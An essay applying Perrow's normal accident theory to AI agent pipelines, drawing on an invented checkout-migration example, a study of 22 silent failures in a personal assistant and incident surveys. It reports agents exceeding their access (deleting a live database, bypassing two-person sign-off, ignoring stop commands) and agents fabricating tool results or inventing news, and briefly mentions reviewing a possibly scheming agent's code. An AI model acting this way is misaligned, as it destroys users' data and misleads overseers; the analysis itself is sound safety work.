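# Tight Coupling and Interactive Complexity in AI Agent Pipelines: A Normal Accident Theory Account

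## Normal accident theory and how agent pipelines work

Normal accident theory, which comes from the sociology of organisations, explains why some technologies fail badly even when nobody involved has done anything seriously wrong. Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which dealt with nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and ships. He argued that small failures in such systems will sometimes combine in ways that no designer foresaw, and faster than people can understand them. He called these accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is inherent in the system, not because they happen often.

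A few researchers have since applied the argument to artificial intelligence (AI). It is clearly relevant to agent pipelines, in which programs built on language models pass work to each other and act through software tools, so that one stage's output becomes another's input or instructions.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The plant used two loops of water. The primary loop carried heat from the reactor core to the secondary loop, where the water turned to steam and drove the turbine.

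Four things went wrong within thirteen seconds, according to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a detailed summary of Perrow's book for a university course. Perhaps a cup of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purifies the secondary water, and this probably caused a false signal that stopped two pumps. Emergency pumps started, but valves that staff had shut during maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. With no heat leaving the primary loop, its pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed, because the light registered only the command to close.

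Cooling water escaped through that valve for well over two hours. Closing a backup valve would have stopped the loss at any point, but nobody knew to do it. No instrument showed how much water covered the core. *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for a gauge. The operators judged the level from the pressurizer, a connected tank, where the reading was high. They feared that this tank would fill completely, which their training told them to prevent, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia article that summarizes the theory, Perrow writes that over half of the core melted, and that the rest might have melted too without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours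 into the accident. The radioactive releases were small, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, focused largely on people. It found human, institutional and mechanical failures, and judged that deficient training had left the staff unprepared. A news report on its work was headlined *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*.

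Perrow blames the system's structure. He points out that three of the four failures had happened before and that the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading signals, and the operators made matters worse by doing what they were trained to do. Even the designers had not realised that pockets of steam could produce such readings. Perrow grants that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he claims that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. One accident cannot establish that, and the Commission's finding about training leaves open the possibility that a better-prepared crew would have recognised the leak. The case establishes only that several minor faults, together with instruments that hid one of them, turned a routine shutdown into a partial meltdown.

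### Complexity and coupling

The theory rests on two properties. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. A system with many parts can still have low interactive complexity. On an assembly line, for example, a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and Perrow calls such systems linear. By contrast, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another. This saves fuel, but when the heat exchanger fails, it upsets both processes at once, and the operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together.

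Parts of a system are tightly coupled when a change in one quickly forces changes in others and there is little time to respond, with few spare resources or alternative routes, and loosely coupled when the opposite is true.

Perrow requires both interactive complexity and tight coupling because people can still understand a failure or recover from it when a system has only one of them. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. If it starts to give way, it may be impossible to save, but everybody can understand what is happening, and engineers can study the sequence in advance. *Book Review Normal Accidents* also classes the assembly line as linear but tightly coupled, since the line must respond promptly to a breakdown at any station or turn out a long run of defective goods. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its members affect each other in ways that nobody plans, and the university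 is somewhat better for it. People can often work around problems because a colleague can take an absent teacher's class, a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision, and students can master the material by several routes.

A tightly coupled system can survive the failures its designers planned for, but a loosely coupled one can often survive unexpected failures too, because people have time to improvise. Interactive complexity produces failures that nobody planned for, so a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled can't rely on either planning or improvisation. Perrow placed familiar systems on a chart with these two properties as its axes, and some of those systems appear below.

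| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research and development firms |

Systems differ in complexity and coupling by degree, and small differences matter. Perrow estimates that perhaps 90 per cent of interactions are linear even in a system prone to these accidents, compared with 99 per cent in a safer one. Complexity and coupling can also change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. This is encouraging for anyone designing a new system, because it means complexity and coupling are partly a matter of choice. Reducing them means giving up some efficiency, which is usually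 why designers accept both.

Tight coupling and complexity also create conflicting demands about who should be in charge. Tight coupling calls for central control, since events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But making sense of an odd combination of small failures takes people close to the work, so complexity calls for decentralised control. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to be centralised and decentralised at the same time.

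### Incidents, accidents and system accidents

Perrow divides a plant into four levels to describe how far a failure has spread. A part is a single item, such as a valve or a meter. A unit is a group of parts that together perform one function, such as a steam generator. A subsystem is made up of several units, such as the secondary cooling loop with its steam generator, purifier, pumps and pipes. The system is the whole plant.

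An event is an accident if it disrupts a subsystem or the whole system, and an incident if it disrupts only a part or a unit, even if the operators have to shut the plant down. Spare pumps, extra valves and other safeguards often sit at the boundary between units and subsystems, so how they behave frequently determines whether an event becomes an incident or an accident.

Perrow then distinguishes accidents by their cause. In a component failure accident, one component fails, or several fail in a sequence that the designers could anticipate. A system accident comes from "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Both begin with the failure of some part, and the amount of damage does not distinguish them. The gas release at Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed thousands of people, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, but in *Accidents, Normal* Perrow denies that either was truly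 a system accident. He attributes both to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers.

System accidents are rare even by Perrow's own estimates. American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that a tenth of these described accidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year across the industry. Most of these stopped far short of a meltdown. He called such accidents normal in the sense that dying is normal for people, even though each person dies only once.

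### One request through an agent pipeline

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when the surrounding software lets its output trigger actions, such as a web search or a file edit, and feeds the results back so it can take another step. In a pipeline, several agents work on one job. Each has its own instructions and tools and works from the text that reaches it, which may be only a small part of what the other agents have handled.

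In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop sends its card payments through an outside payment company. The payment company has released a new version of its interface (the rules for the messages the shop's software must send) and will soon switch off the old one. A manager at the shop types a request to move the checkout to the new version.

The request goes to an orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results. The orchestrator has a research agent find out what has changed. The research agent searches the payment company's documentation and returns a short note. Its main point is that the new version takes amounts in cents instead of dollars. The orchestrator copies the note into its instruction to a coding agent. The coding agent edits the checkout code to fit the note, without opening the documentation itself, and passes the result to a test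 tool.

The test tool is conventional software with no language model in it. It places trial orders on a practice server that the payment company maintains, compares the sums charged with the sums due, and returns a pass or a list of failures. Failures go back to the coding agent for another attempt. If the code passes, the orchestrator calls a deployment tool, which copies the new code to the servers that customers use. The orchestrator then reports to the manager that the work is done. In this basic version, no person reviews anything between the request and the report.

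Perrow's levels fit the arrangement tolerably well:

- A part is a single instruction, a search result, one test or a stored password.
- A unit is an agent together with its instructions and tools, or a complete tool such as the one that runs the tests.
- A subsystem is a group of units with a common function. The research agent and its document sources gather information, the coding agent and the test tool build the change, and the deployment tool and the live servers release it.
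- The system is the whole pipeline together with the checkout that it alters. The customers and the payment company stand outside it.

Other divisions are possible. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes Perrow's admission that one could "argue interminably over the dividing line between part, unit, and subsystem", and recommends repeating an analysis with the line in different places. For example, if the orchestrator, the research agent and the coding agent all run on the same language model, an analyst can treat the model as a part of each agent or as one shared unit. Treating it as a shared unit makes it much easier to notice that a single flaw in the model could affect all three agents.

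Suppose the research agent finds a page about the old version, and its note gives amounts in dollars. The coding agent writes code to match. For a $20 order, the code sends the number 20, the practice server charges 20 cents, and a test fails. The coding agent has to try again, and the event remains an incident.

Suppose instead that the note is correct but the practice server is down, and the test tool falls back on saved replies from the previous year, when amounts were still in dollars. The code sends 2,000, but the saved replies are for 20, so a test fails again. Either fault alone is caught, but if both occur on the same day, the code sends 20, which matches the saved replies, and every test passes. The orchestrator deploys the change, and the shop starts selling $20 goods for 20 cents.

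That would be a small system accident in Perrow's sense, because two faults interact through the very check that would have caught either of them. The pass resembles the light at Three Mile Island in that it correctly records one thing while the orchestrator treats it as evidence of another. A component failure accident could produce the same loss. If the test tool never compared the sums, the wrong note would lead to wrong code and the wrong code to wrong charges, a sequence any designer could predict. The distinction is less firm than it sounds, because calling an event a system accident depends on a judgement about what its designers could have anticipated. Once somebody has described the coincidence of the two faults, it looks easy to foresee, and a careful designer might well have made the test tool report that it was using saved replies.

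### The first applications to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems meet both of Perrow's conditions and may be even more susceptible to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Their workings are opaque, and systems that operate on networks or in competition can act faster than a person can intervene. He added that safety measures can create problems of their own, since an automatic monitor is another interacting part that may fail unnoticed, and operators who trust a machine may approve whatever it proposes. He thought the danger was smaller where human organisations carry out the decisions at their own pace, as when courts use an algorithm's advice on sentencing, because people have time to notice errors. His argument rests on analogy and on earlier accidents, including those in which Patriot air-defence systems shot down friendly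 aircraft during the 2003 Gulf War, and he called his proposals largely speculative.

Perrow's complexity concerns interactions between parts, whereas the opacity of a neural network lies inside one part. A network that nobody can interpret could still sit in a simple, fairly linear chain if it had good checks on either side. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) conflates opacity with complexity when it cites the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as evidence of complexity. Its example of machine translation is closer to what Perrow meant. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, each with checks that could stop an error from going further. A single network later replaced the steps, which also removed the checks. Agent pipelines have separate steps again, but developers have to build the checks.

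Bianchi and colleagues were more cautious than Maas about coupling. They judged the AI of their day complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems piped models together, and they expected this to change. Agent pipelines do pipe models together. Bianchi and colleagues also proposed two additions to Perrow's scheme. One is availability, since almost anyone can obtain and connect AI models, while the materials for a nuclear reactor are hard to get. The other is incompleteness, since a model goes into use once it reaches a certain level of accuracy and may do worse on data unlike its training data. Their historical support is weaker, because they describe Chernobyl as unfolding much as Perrow had outlined, whereas Perrow attributed it to avoidable mistakes.

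Williams and Yampolskiy tried to turn normal accident theory into a procedure. An analyst rates the coupling around an AI component and the complexity of its interactions, then looks up the risk of a system accident in a table that runs from low to catastrophic. To judge whether people could intervene, the analyst also considers how long an output takes to have its effect, how much of the system's state people can observe, how often anybody looks, and how easily they can correct a fault. In the shop's pipeline, automatic release might count as high coupling. With moderately complex interactions, the risk rating would be high. If a delay before release reduced the coupling to medium, the risk rating would also fall to medium.

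These ratings help organise an assessor's judgement, but they still depend on it. Williams and Yampolskiy concede that the difference between linear and complex interactions is ultimately subjective, because a process that baffles a beginner can look simple to an experienced operator. When they tried the method on a robot vacuum cleaner, they put the worst damage at a few hundred dollars. They added a footnote acknowledging that a similar machine had done more harm than they had thought possible by getting tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

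Researchers disagree about remedies. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen that requires a person to approve an operation, which in the shop's pipeline would come between the passed tests and the deployment tool. Maas warns against relying on that alone, since the person may simply end up taking the blame. Williams and Yampolskiy advise reducing complexity around the AI component and adding centralised control. Centralised control raises the difficulty Perrow described, because the central controller in the shop's pipeline is the orchestrator, which receives only a pass from the test tool.

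## How unplanned interactions arise in agent pipelines

The shop's goods were mispriced because a wrong note happened to match some old replies, although the planned sequence of work did not connect the two. Perrow's theory is largely about unplanned connections like this one.

*Accidents, Normal* lists eight features of systems in which unplanned interactions are likely. One is interconnected subsystems, which a pipeline has by definition. Another is limited substitutions, which also count towards tight coupling. The other six are proximity, common-mode connections, feedback loops, multiple interacting controls, indirect information and limited understanding. All six appear in the records of a single AI assistant, whose owner spent eight weeks documenting failures that had triggered no alarm.

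### One assistant and 22 silent failures

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that Wu designed and operates. The assistant runs on one Mac and uses OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects language models to messaging services such as WhatsApp. About 40 scheduled jobs gather notes, summarise research and send the results to the user, using models from eight providers. The system has 4,286 unit tests, which each check a small piece of code, and 827 governance checks, which compare the system with written rules about how it should be set up and behave.

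Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 failures in live use that occurred while every automated indicator showed success. In eight, someone had skipped an operational step or a diagnostic tool had given a false reading. In five, the software discarded an error or removed information about its cause. Four came from code that made a wrong assumption about its environment. In another four, a failure produced plausible but false content, and the last came from a quirk of the operating system.

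Wu reports that the failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage. A person found roughly 70 per cent of the failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. The unit tests found almost none. Wu concedes that this is partly true by definition, since a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent failure.

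The study covers one system on one computer, and Wu does not claim that the proportions would hold elsewhere. Wu and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, developed the system, wrote the incident reports and classified the causes, and no independent person repeated the classification. Claude also drafted the manuscript under Wu's supervision. The incident reports are public, so other people can check the events more easily than the judgements about their causes. Failures that were still silent in June are missing, so the longest silence may well have exceeded 60 days.

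### Perrow's features in an agent pipeline

Parts of a plant can affect each other simply because they are close together. Perrow complains that pools of spent fuel sit on top of nuclear plants, where a power failure could set them off, though no engineering need puts them there. The equivalent space in an agent pipeline is the context, which is all the text a model receives before it produces its output. In Wu's system, a monitoring program sent the user an alert, and the software saved it in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later the user asked an unrelated question about the system's architecture. The shared chat history formed a hidden link between the alert and this question, so the model's reply referred to a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to loosen a security setting by giving a scheduling program access to the whole disk.

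A common-mode connection exists when several parts depend on the same thing. In one system, an evening digest failed two days running because daytime jobs had used up a free quota that the digest also relied on. The quota was a hidden link between these jobs, which were all using one fallback provider because the system had already cut off its main model provider after errors. The provider's reply explained the problem, but three programs relayed the error and each passed on less of it, until the user saw only "502: Bad Gateway".

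Agents that run on the same language model also have a common-mode connection. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of five fraud-detection agents built on one model. Fraudsters find a wording that the model misclassifies, all five agents miss the fraud, and their agreement produces a high confidence score.

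Feedback loops arise when a part's output comes back as its input. *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (Wu, 2026) describes one that began when a new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the computer's schedule. The user noticed after 48 hours. Wu then had the regular audit compare the list of intended jobs with the schedule and add whatever was missing. One entry had its name in an unexpected format, which apparently kept the audit from recognising a job that was already there, and a duplicate kept coming back. The name was harmless until the audit could change the schedule it was inspecting. Wu now allows audits only to observe. Agents can also form a loop by reading each other's conclusions. Reid and colleagues argue that each agent that agrees puts more pressure on the rest to agree, even if none of them was very confident at first.

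Controls that each work correctly on their own can still defeat each other through a hidden link, such as a file name. An agent in Wu's system finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file it had named HEARTBEAT.md. The runtime, the software that keeps the agents running, reserved that name. Any text in the file triggered a routine that prompted the model to send a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. A separate control deleted that acknowledgement from outgoing messages, so the user's messages got no visible answer for 13 hours.

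Operators often have to rely on indirect information, as the staff at Three Mile Island did when they judged the water in the core from the level in another tank. The longest silence in Wu's study, 60 days, began when backups to an external disk started failing. An operating system security rule was blocking scheduled programs from the disk. The same rule blocked the diagnostic programs, a hidden link between the backups and the tools for checking them. The diagnostics returned nothing, and the system wrongly recorded their empty results as normal. Wu and Claude tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks before the operating system's log showed that the programs had been blocked.

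Limited understanding, in Perrow's sense, means that people do not fully know how the processes they run will behave. This is hard to avoid with language models because they usually, but not always, follow a requested format. One of Wu's programs parsed a model's output by counting lines. Occasionally the model left out a line, every later item moved up one place, and users received messages with a row of separator characters for a title. The program's reliance on line positions was the hidden link between the input (the omitted line) and the fault (the scrambled message). Tests are little help when they are based on the programmer's mistaken assumption. In another case, 12 tests passed because they used a heading style that the live program never produced.

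Matching incidents to features takes some judgement, and the reserved file could equally illustrate proximity. The incidents show that none of Perrow's features depends on industrial equipment, but not that the features are more common in agent pipelines than in other software. The shared quota, the faulty timetable and the blocked diagnostic tools could all have occurred in a system without a language model.

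### How an error turns into a report

A conventional program that expects a number usually stops if it receives an error message instead. A language model accepts any text, and anything in its context can act as an instruction or a premise. The alert in the chat history acted as an instruction. In another case, Wu's system gave a model a list of research papers closely related to the user's project, to add background to an evening digest. The model took the list as a premise, inferred that the project must have been released, and announced the public release of a version number that appeared only in an internal log. The list was accurate, but nothing in the context explained what it was for.

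Agents can also interpret the same word differently. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that manages an electricity grid and reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail but cannot yet carry a full load. A communications agent takes the word to mean "fixed" and tells the public to use power normally, which overloads the substation. A conventional program would probably have sent a code with one agreed meaning.

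The clearest case in Wu's study began with a malformed character and ended with an invented news story. It occurred in a job that runs at night and sends about 290 notes to a language model in groups, asking for the important points. The job then asks a model to look for connections among the results.

1. A note that the system had copied from the web contained a character that the software could not encode. The program preparing a request to the model crashed partway through and left the request incomplete.
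2. The software that passes requests to the model providers rejected the incomplete request with an HTTP 400 error, the standard web code for a bad request.
3. The job's logging function wrote the error to the same output channel that carried the model's answers. The next program saved everything on that channel as results, so its store filled with error messages.
4. The model that was supposed to find connections received these messages in place of the important points. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and no such crisis existed.
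5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest. No test failed and no alarm went off.

Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer. The trigger starts the trouble, and in this case it was the malformed character. The amplifier is the design flaw that spreads the trouble, which here was logging errors to the results channel. The concealer keeps people from noticing, and here it was a well-written digest that looked like all the others. Wu argues that repairing only the trigger achieves little, because there will always be another odd character on the web, whereas a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers. The most important repair was a single redirection operator that sent error messages to a separate channel.

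Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" and regards it as specific to systems that use language models. Only three of the four incidents in the category clearly support that view. In the fourth, a call to the model failed, and an ordinary program filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it. The result looked plausible enough to go unnoticed for weeks. Ordinary software can evidently also produce false output that looks real, though it couldn't have invented a crisis at a named company.

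Controlled experiments are stronger evidence for the mechanism than a handful of incidents. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and set up the tool so that it never returned a usable value. They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or blamed a nonexistent policy or limitation. With a typical set of instructions, 14.1 per cent of replies from the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, were dishonest.

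The rate of dishonest replies depended almost entirely on how the tool reported its failure. None of the replies were dishonest when the tool returned a status of "error", but 45.3 per cent were when it returned "ok" with the value blacked out. The false digest in Wu's study fits this pattern, because the error message arrived where results belonged.

Sethi and colleagues also inspected the standard instructions of nine widely used agent frameworks, and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. When they required the model to label the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, dishonest replies fell from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent. The main comparison used only one model, and a second model from the same family graded the replies, but three other models showed the same general pattern. An agent may also report results from a tool it never called. *Measuring What Tool-Using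 LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) relates this problem to the design of the software around the model.

### What the governance checks caught

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks already in place could have caught them. The checks could not have fully prevented any of the incidents and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, they missed the problem because nobody had thought of that kind of failure. Wu judged that the checks added after each incident would be at least half effective at preventing a recurrence in 13 cases (87 per cent). Wu concludes that audits are good at preventing repeat failures but poor at predicting new ones.

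The zero is weaker evidence against the checks than it seems, because the study includes only failures that got past them and cannot show how many others they prevented. The study does show that a large set of passing checks gave no assurance about problems the checks' designers had not imagined, which is close to what Perrow would expect.

The 87 per cent is a forecast by the people who wrote the checks, but it has some basis because they tested each new check by deliberately causing the fault it was meant to detect. One check failed to react in its test, which led Wu to discover that 67 older checks had passed every time for months without running any code. Wu also found that lessons lasted only once an automatic scan enforced them across the whole system. Two days after Wu restored a missing line of code in one place, the same omission turned up in eight others because an automated editing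 tool had repeated the mistake.

### Whether failures come from the combinations

Wu's broadest claim is that incidents arise in the "seams" between parts and that none of the failing parts was complex. The parts included a one-line list entry and a default setting, each of which Wu describes as correct on its own. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of parts, and tests cover only the combinations somebody has imagined.

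*EAIR* (2026), which deals with agents inside companies, looks for risks at the boundaries between agents. It lists normal accidents among the ideas that anticipated its categories. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesizes that a group of agents can fail even if every one of them is perfectly aligned, meaning that each behaves as its designers intended.

Wu's own incidents support the claim only in part. A program that scrambles a message whenever the model omits a line is defective by itself, and so is a check that runs no code. Wu also included only failures that had gone unnoticed, which favours combinations because every case then contains at least one fault and one gap in detection. One of the failing parts may also have been complex, since the language model is by far the most complicated part of the system. Wu can exclude the model from the failing parts only by treating the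 invented crisis as normal behaviour for a model with error messages in its context. That is reasonable, but it means that the model's normal behaviour makes the combination dangerous.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested this more directly with single agents in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and introduced one type of tool fault into each run. Across 2,100 runs in total, the best agent ended about 6 per cent of its runs by stating a wrong answer as fact, and the worst did so in about 26 per cent.

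Partial data led to false answers most often, in 38.3 per cent of runs. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a sales file, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. When permission was refused, only 15.3 per cent of runs ended in a false answer, and the agent usually reported that it could not get the data. Kaynar and colleagues also tried explicitly instructing the agent never to invent values, which reduced false answers overall but not those caused by partial data, since an agent that has not noticed the missing data has no reason to think its answer is invented.

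An error seems most likely to get through when the remaining data looks like a complete answer. Half a sales file, for example, still adds up to a total. This may explain why cut-off replies produced the fewest dishonest answers of any unreported failure in Sethi and colleagues' main test, at 3.5 per cent. Those replies broke off before the requested value, so there was nothing to pass on.

One ordinary fault and one agent can therefore produce a false total, without the rare coincidence of conditions that Wu's account emphasises. Any designer could anticipate a truncated file, and Perrow would call damage from one a component failure accident. A narrower version of Wu's claim still holds. The error arises at the boundary between tool and agent, when the agent treats a partial file as complete, and testing either of them alone might never reveal it. The choice of agent still matters. Kaynar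 and colleagues found that the type of fault explained about 6 per cent of the variation in false answers and the choice of model about 4 per cent, leaving most of it unexplained.

Studies of accidents alone cannot show how much combinations of conditions matter. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow points out that industrial investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them, but nobody examines the plants that had both conditions and no accident. Wu's reports describe in detail which conditions came together each time, but they don't include how often the same conditions came together without harm. Without that count, it is hard to say which combinations are dangerous.

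Most of the failures Wu describes also left plenty of time to act. The backups failed for 60 days, and anyone who knew could have stepped in at any point. The assistant is therefore complex but mostly loosely coupled, and the reported consequences were mainly missing messages, false digests and failed backups.

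## How tight coupling shortens the time to stop a fault

Some faults leave far less time to act than the failing backups in Wu's assistant did. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) that a coding agent on a routine task deleted a company's live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Nobody could have stepped in before the damage was complete.

*Accidents, Normal* lists six features of tight coupling, each with an opposite in loose coupling. An analyst can check a pipeline's design for all six before anything goes wrong.

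| Feature of tight coupling | Sign of it in an agent pipeline | Looser alternative |
|---|---|---|
| No delay possible | Each stage starts as soon as the last one finishes | Work can wait until somebody looks at it |
| Fixed sequence | The stages always run in the same order | A stage can run later, or again, without upsetting the rest |
| Only one method | A single tool or supplier can do the job | Another tool or a person can do it differently |
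| Little slack | The pipeline has no spare time, quota or staff | Spare capacity can absorb a failed attempt |
| Only designed-in buffers | Nothing limits a fault except the checks in the code | People also come across safeguards that nobody planned |
| Only designed-in substitutes | One named fallback takes over from a failed part | Staff can improvise a replacement |

The online shop's pipeline has most of these signs. The deployment tool runs as soon as the tests pass, the order of the stages never changes, and only one practice server can check the sums. The pipeline was designed to use saved replies in place of that server, and they let the wrong price through. A more loosely coupled shop might also have an unplanned safeguard, such as a bookkeeper who notices that the day's takings are too low.

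Perrow's list of the features of tight coupling describes what is possible in a system, such as whether a step can be delayed. Engineers can't pause some chemical reactions to discuss a problem, but they can usually delay acting on a set of test results, so much of a pipeline's tight coupling is optional.

### Time, data and authority

Perrow's features of tight coupling mainly concern time and spare resources. In an agent pipeline, it helps to separate three kinds of coupling. Two stages are tightly coupled in time if the second acts soon after the first, and in data if the second must rely on the first's output. They are tightly coupled in authority if one can act with permissions granted to the other or granted for a different purpose.

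A pipeline can be loosely coupled in time but tightly coupled in data. The shop's coding agent relies entirely on the research agent's note. If the orchestrator held a wrong note for a week before passing it on, the coding agent would still write the wrong code. Having the coding agent read the payment company's documentation itself would loosen the coupling in data and hardly slow the work.

Coupling in authority can remove the time to stop a fault, because a waiting period gives no protection against an agent with enough authority to skip it. Wang and colleagues describe how Kiro, a coding agent made by Amazon, inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug in December 2025. Changes to live systems normally required two people to sign off, but the inherited access let the agent bypass this rule. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working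 on, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The agent in the nine-second deletion used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also permitted destructive operations on the live database.

### Counting actions before a fault is stopped

A simple formula shows how speed and response time combine:

*actions taken on a fault = action rate × (time to detect + time to stop)*

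The time to detect a fault runs from when it enters the pipeline until a person or program recognises it. The time to stop it runs from that recognition until the pipeline takes no more actions that depend on the fault.

Suppose a pipeline takes 30 actions a minute, and its operators need eight minutes to notice a fault and two more to halt the work. The pipeline takes 300 actions between the fault and the halt. A pipeline that takes one action a minute would take only 10 in the same time. To limit the faster pipeline to 10 actions, the operators would have to notice the fault and halt the work within 20 seconds, which is hardly realistic for people who are not already watching.

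*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) includes limits on the speed of interactions among the remedies suggested by Maas's argument. Such limits would lower the action rate. The alternative is to respond faster, and software can respond faster than people. *Agentic RDZ* (2026) compares two automatic responses in a system that manages radio interference. In ten trials, an agent-run loop took a median of 73.74 seconds to detect the interference, choose a response, carry it out and verify the result. A preset reflex computed its decision in 0.14 milliseconds, but the full response took longer because the system measured interference only every 100 milliseconds.

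A pipeline running at 30 actions a minute would take about 37 actions during the agent's loop, while the reflex would probably finish before the next action. The reflex is fast because its designers chose the protective action in advance. This makes it a designed-in buffer in Perrow's sense, so it offers little help with a fault they didn't foresee. The agent's loop is slower, but it can diagnose the problem and choose among responses.

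Stopping a fault can take a long time even when somebody detects it immediately. Wang and colleagues recount how a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent start deleting her email. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, so she had to get to her computer to end the process. By then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

Wang and colleagues examined 695 reported incidents involving AI agents, which they define broadly enough to include chatbots. In 60 of the incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of those 60, the agent had high autonomy, meaning that it took the lead and people were involved only at intervals. The formula would predict this, but Wang and colleagues warn that their counts reflect which failures became public, not how common each kind is.

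The formula measures exposure but doesn't account for how much damage each action does. Deleting a database does far more harm than sending an unnecessary message, and some actions can't be undone. If a single action could ruin the business, even a very low count could be disastrous. The formula also assumes a steady rate.

### Why delay alone is not protection

A slow pipeline can still act on a fault many times if nobody detects it. At one action an hour, a pipeline would take 1,440 actions in 60 days, the longest time that Wu recorded a failure going undetected. That is nearly five times as many as the fast pipeline takes in ten minutes. Wu found that silent failures took ten to a hundred times as long to detect as to repair, so a quicker repair would have made little difference.

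*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, reports that silent failures seldom appear in reliability statistics. Wang and colleagues describe one in which a coding agent from Lovable, a company whose product builds applications, reversed the logic of a login check, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. Nothing in the process of building and publishing the applications caught the error, so more than 170 applications went out with it, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

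Errors also go unnoticed when people are closely involved. In 152 of the 695 incidents, no one noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 114 of these, autonomy was low, meaning a person took part at each step. The same caution applies to these counts, but the cases at least show that a person's presence does not guarantee detection.

Some measures of response time leave out the silent period. *AIR* (2026), which tests a system for handling incidents caused by agents, starts timing when an incident triggers a rule. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) scores how quickly an agent contains harm after becoming aware of it. Both are reasonable tests of the response itself, but a system could do well on either and still leave a fault running for weeks, because neither counts the time before the fault is detected.

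Slack therefore helps only if something detects the fault while there is still time to stop the work. Suppose the shop waits an hour between passing the tests and releasing the new checkout. If nobody examines the code in that hour, the shop still sells $20 goods for 20 cents, but starts an hour later. If the shop's only independent check runs once a day, at a time unrelated to releases, it will fall within that hour for about one release in 24. The wait becomes useful if the shop uses it to place a real order and compare the charge with the price.

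### Three agent designs on Perrow's chart

A research assistant that writes reports for a person to read is a complex, loosely coupled system, like a university or a research firm. Text from anywhere on the web can enter its context, which makes unplanned interactions likely. But the coupling is loose because the assistant has no authority to act on its findings, and the reader can delay using a report, check its sources, consult somebody else or ignore it.

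This placement assumes that the reader uses the time. Wang and colleagues include an A$440,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte produced for an Australian government department with the help of a language model. The report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm identified the errors only after publication.

**A code agent that opens change requests** is also complex, because an edit can affect any part of a program that relies on the edited code. It is less tightly coupled than an agent that releases code directly, because its proposed edits stay separate from the main code until somebody accepts, or "merges", them. Until then, a reviewer can reject an edit, ask for another version or wait.

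Merging code automatically tightens the coupling sharply, because the code can reach a product before anyone has responded to a problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers this risk for an agent that may be scheming, or secretly working against its developers' intentions, and calls for a review before the merge instead of an audit afterwards. If a problem is still found later, the developers have to trace everything the agent has contributed since its last known clean state, remove it from every build and check it again. A reliable review keeps this design around the middle of the coupling axis rather than close to the top.

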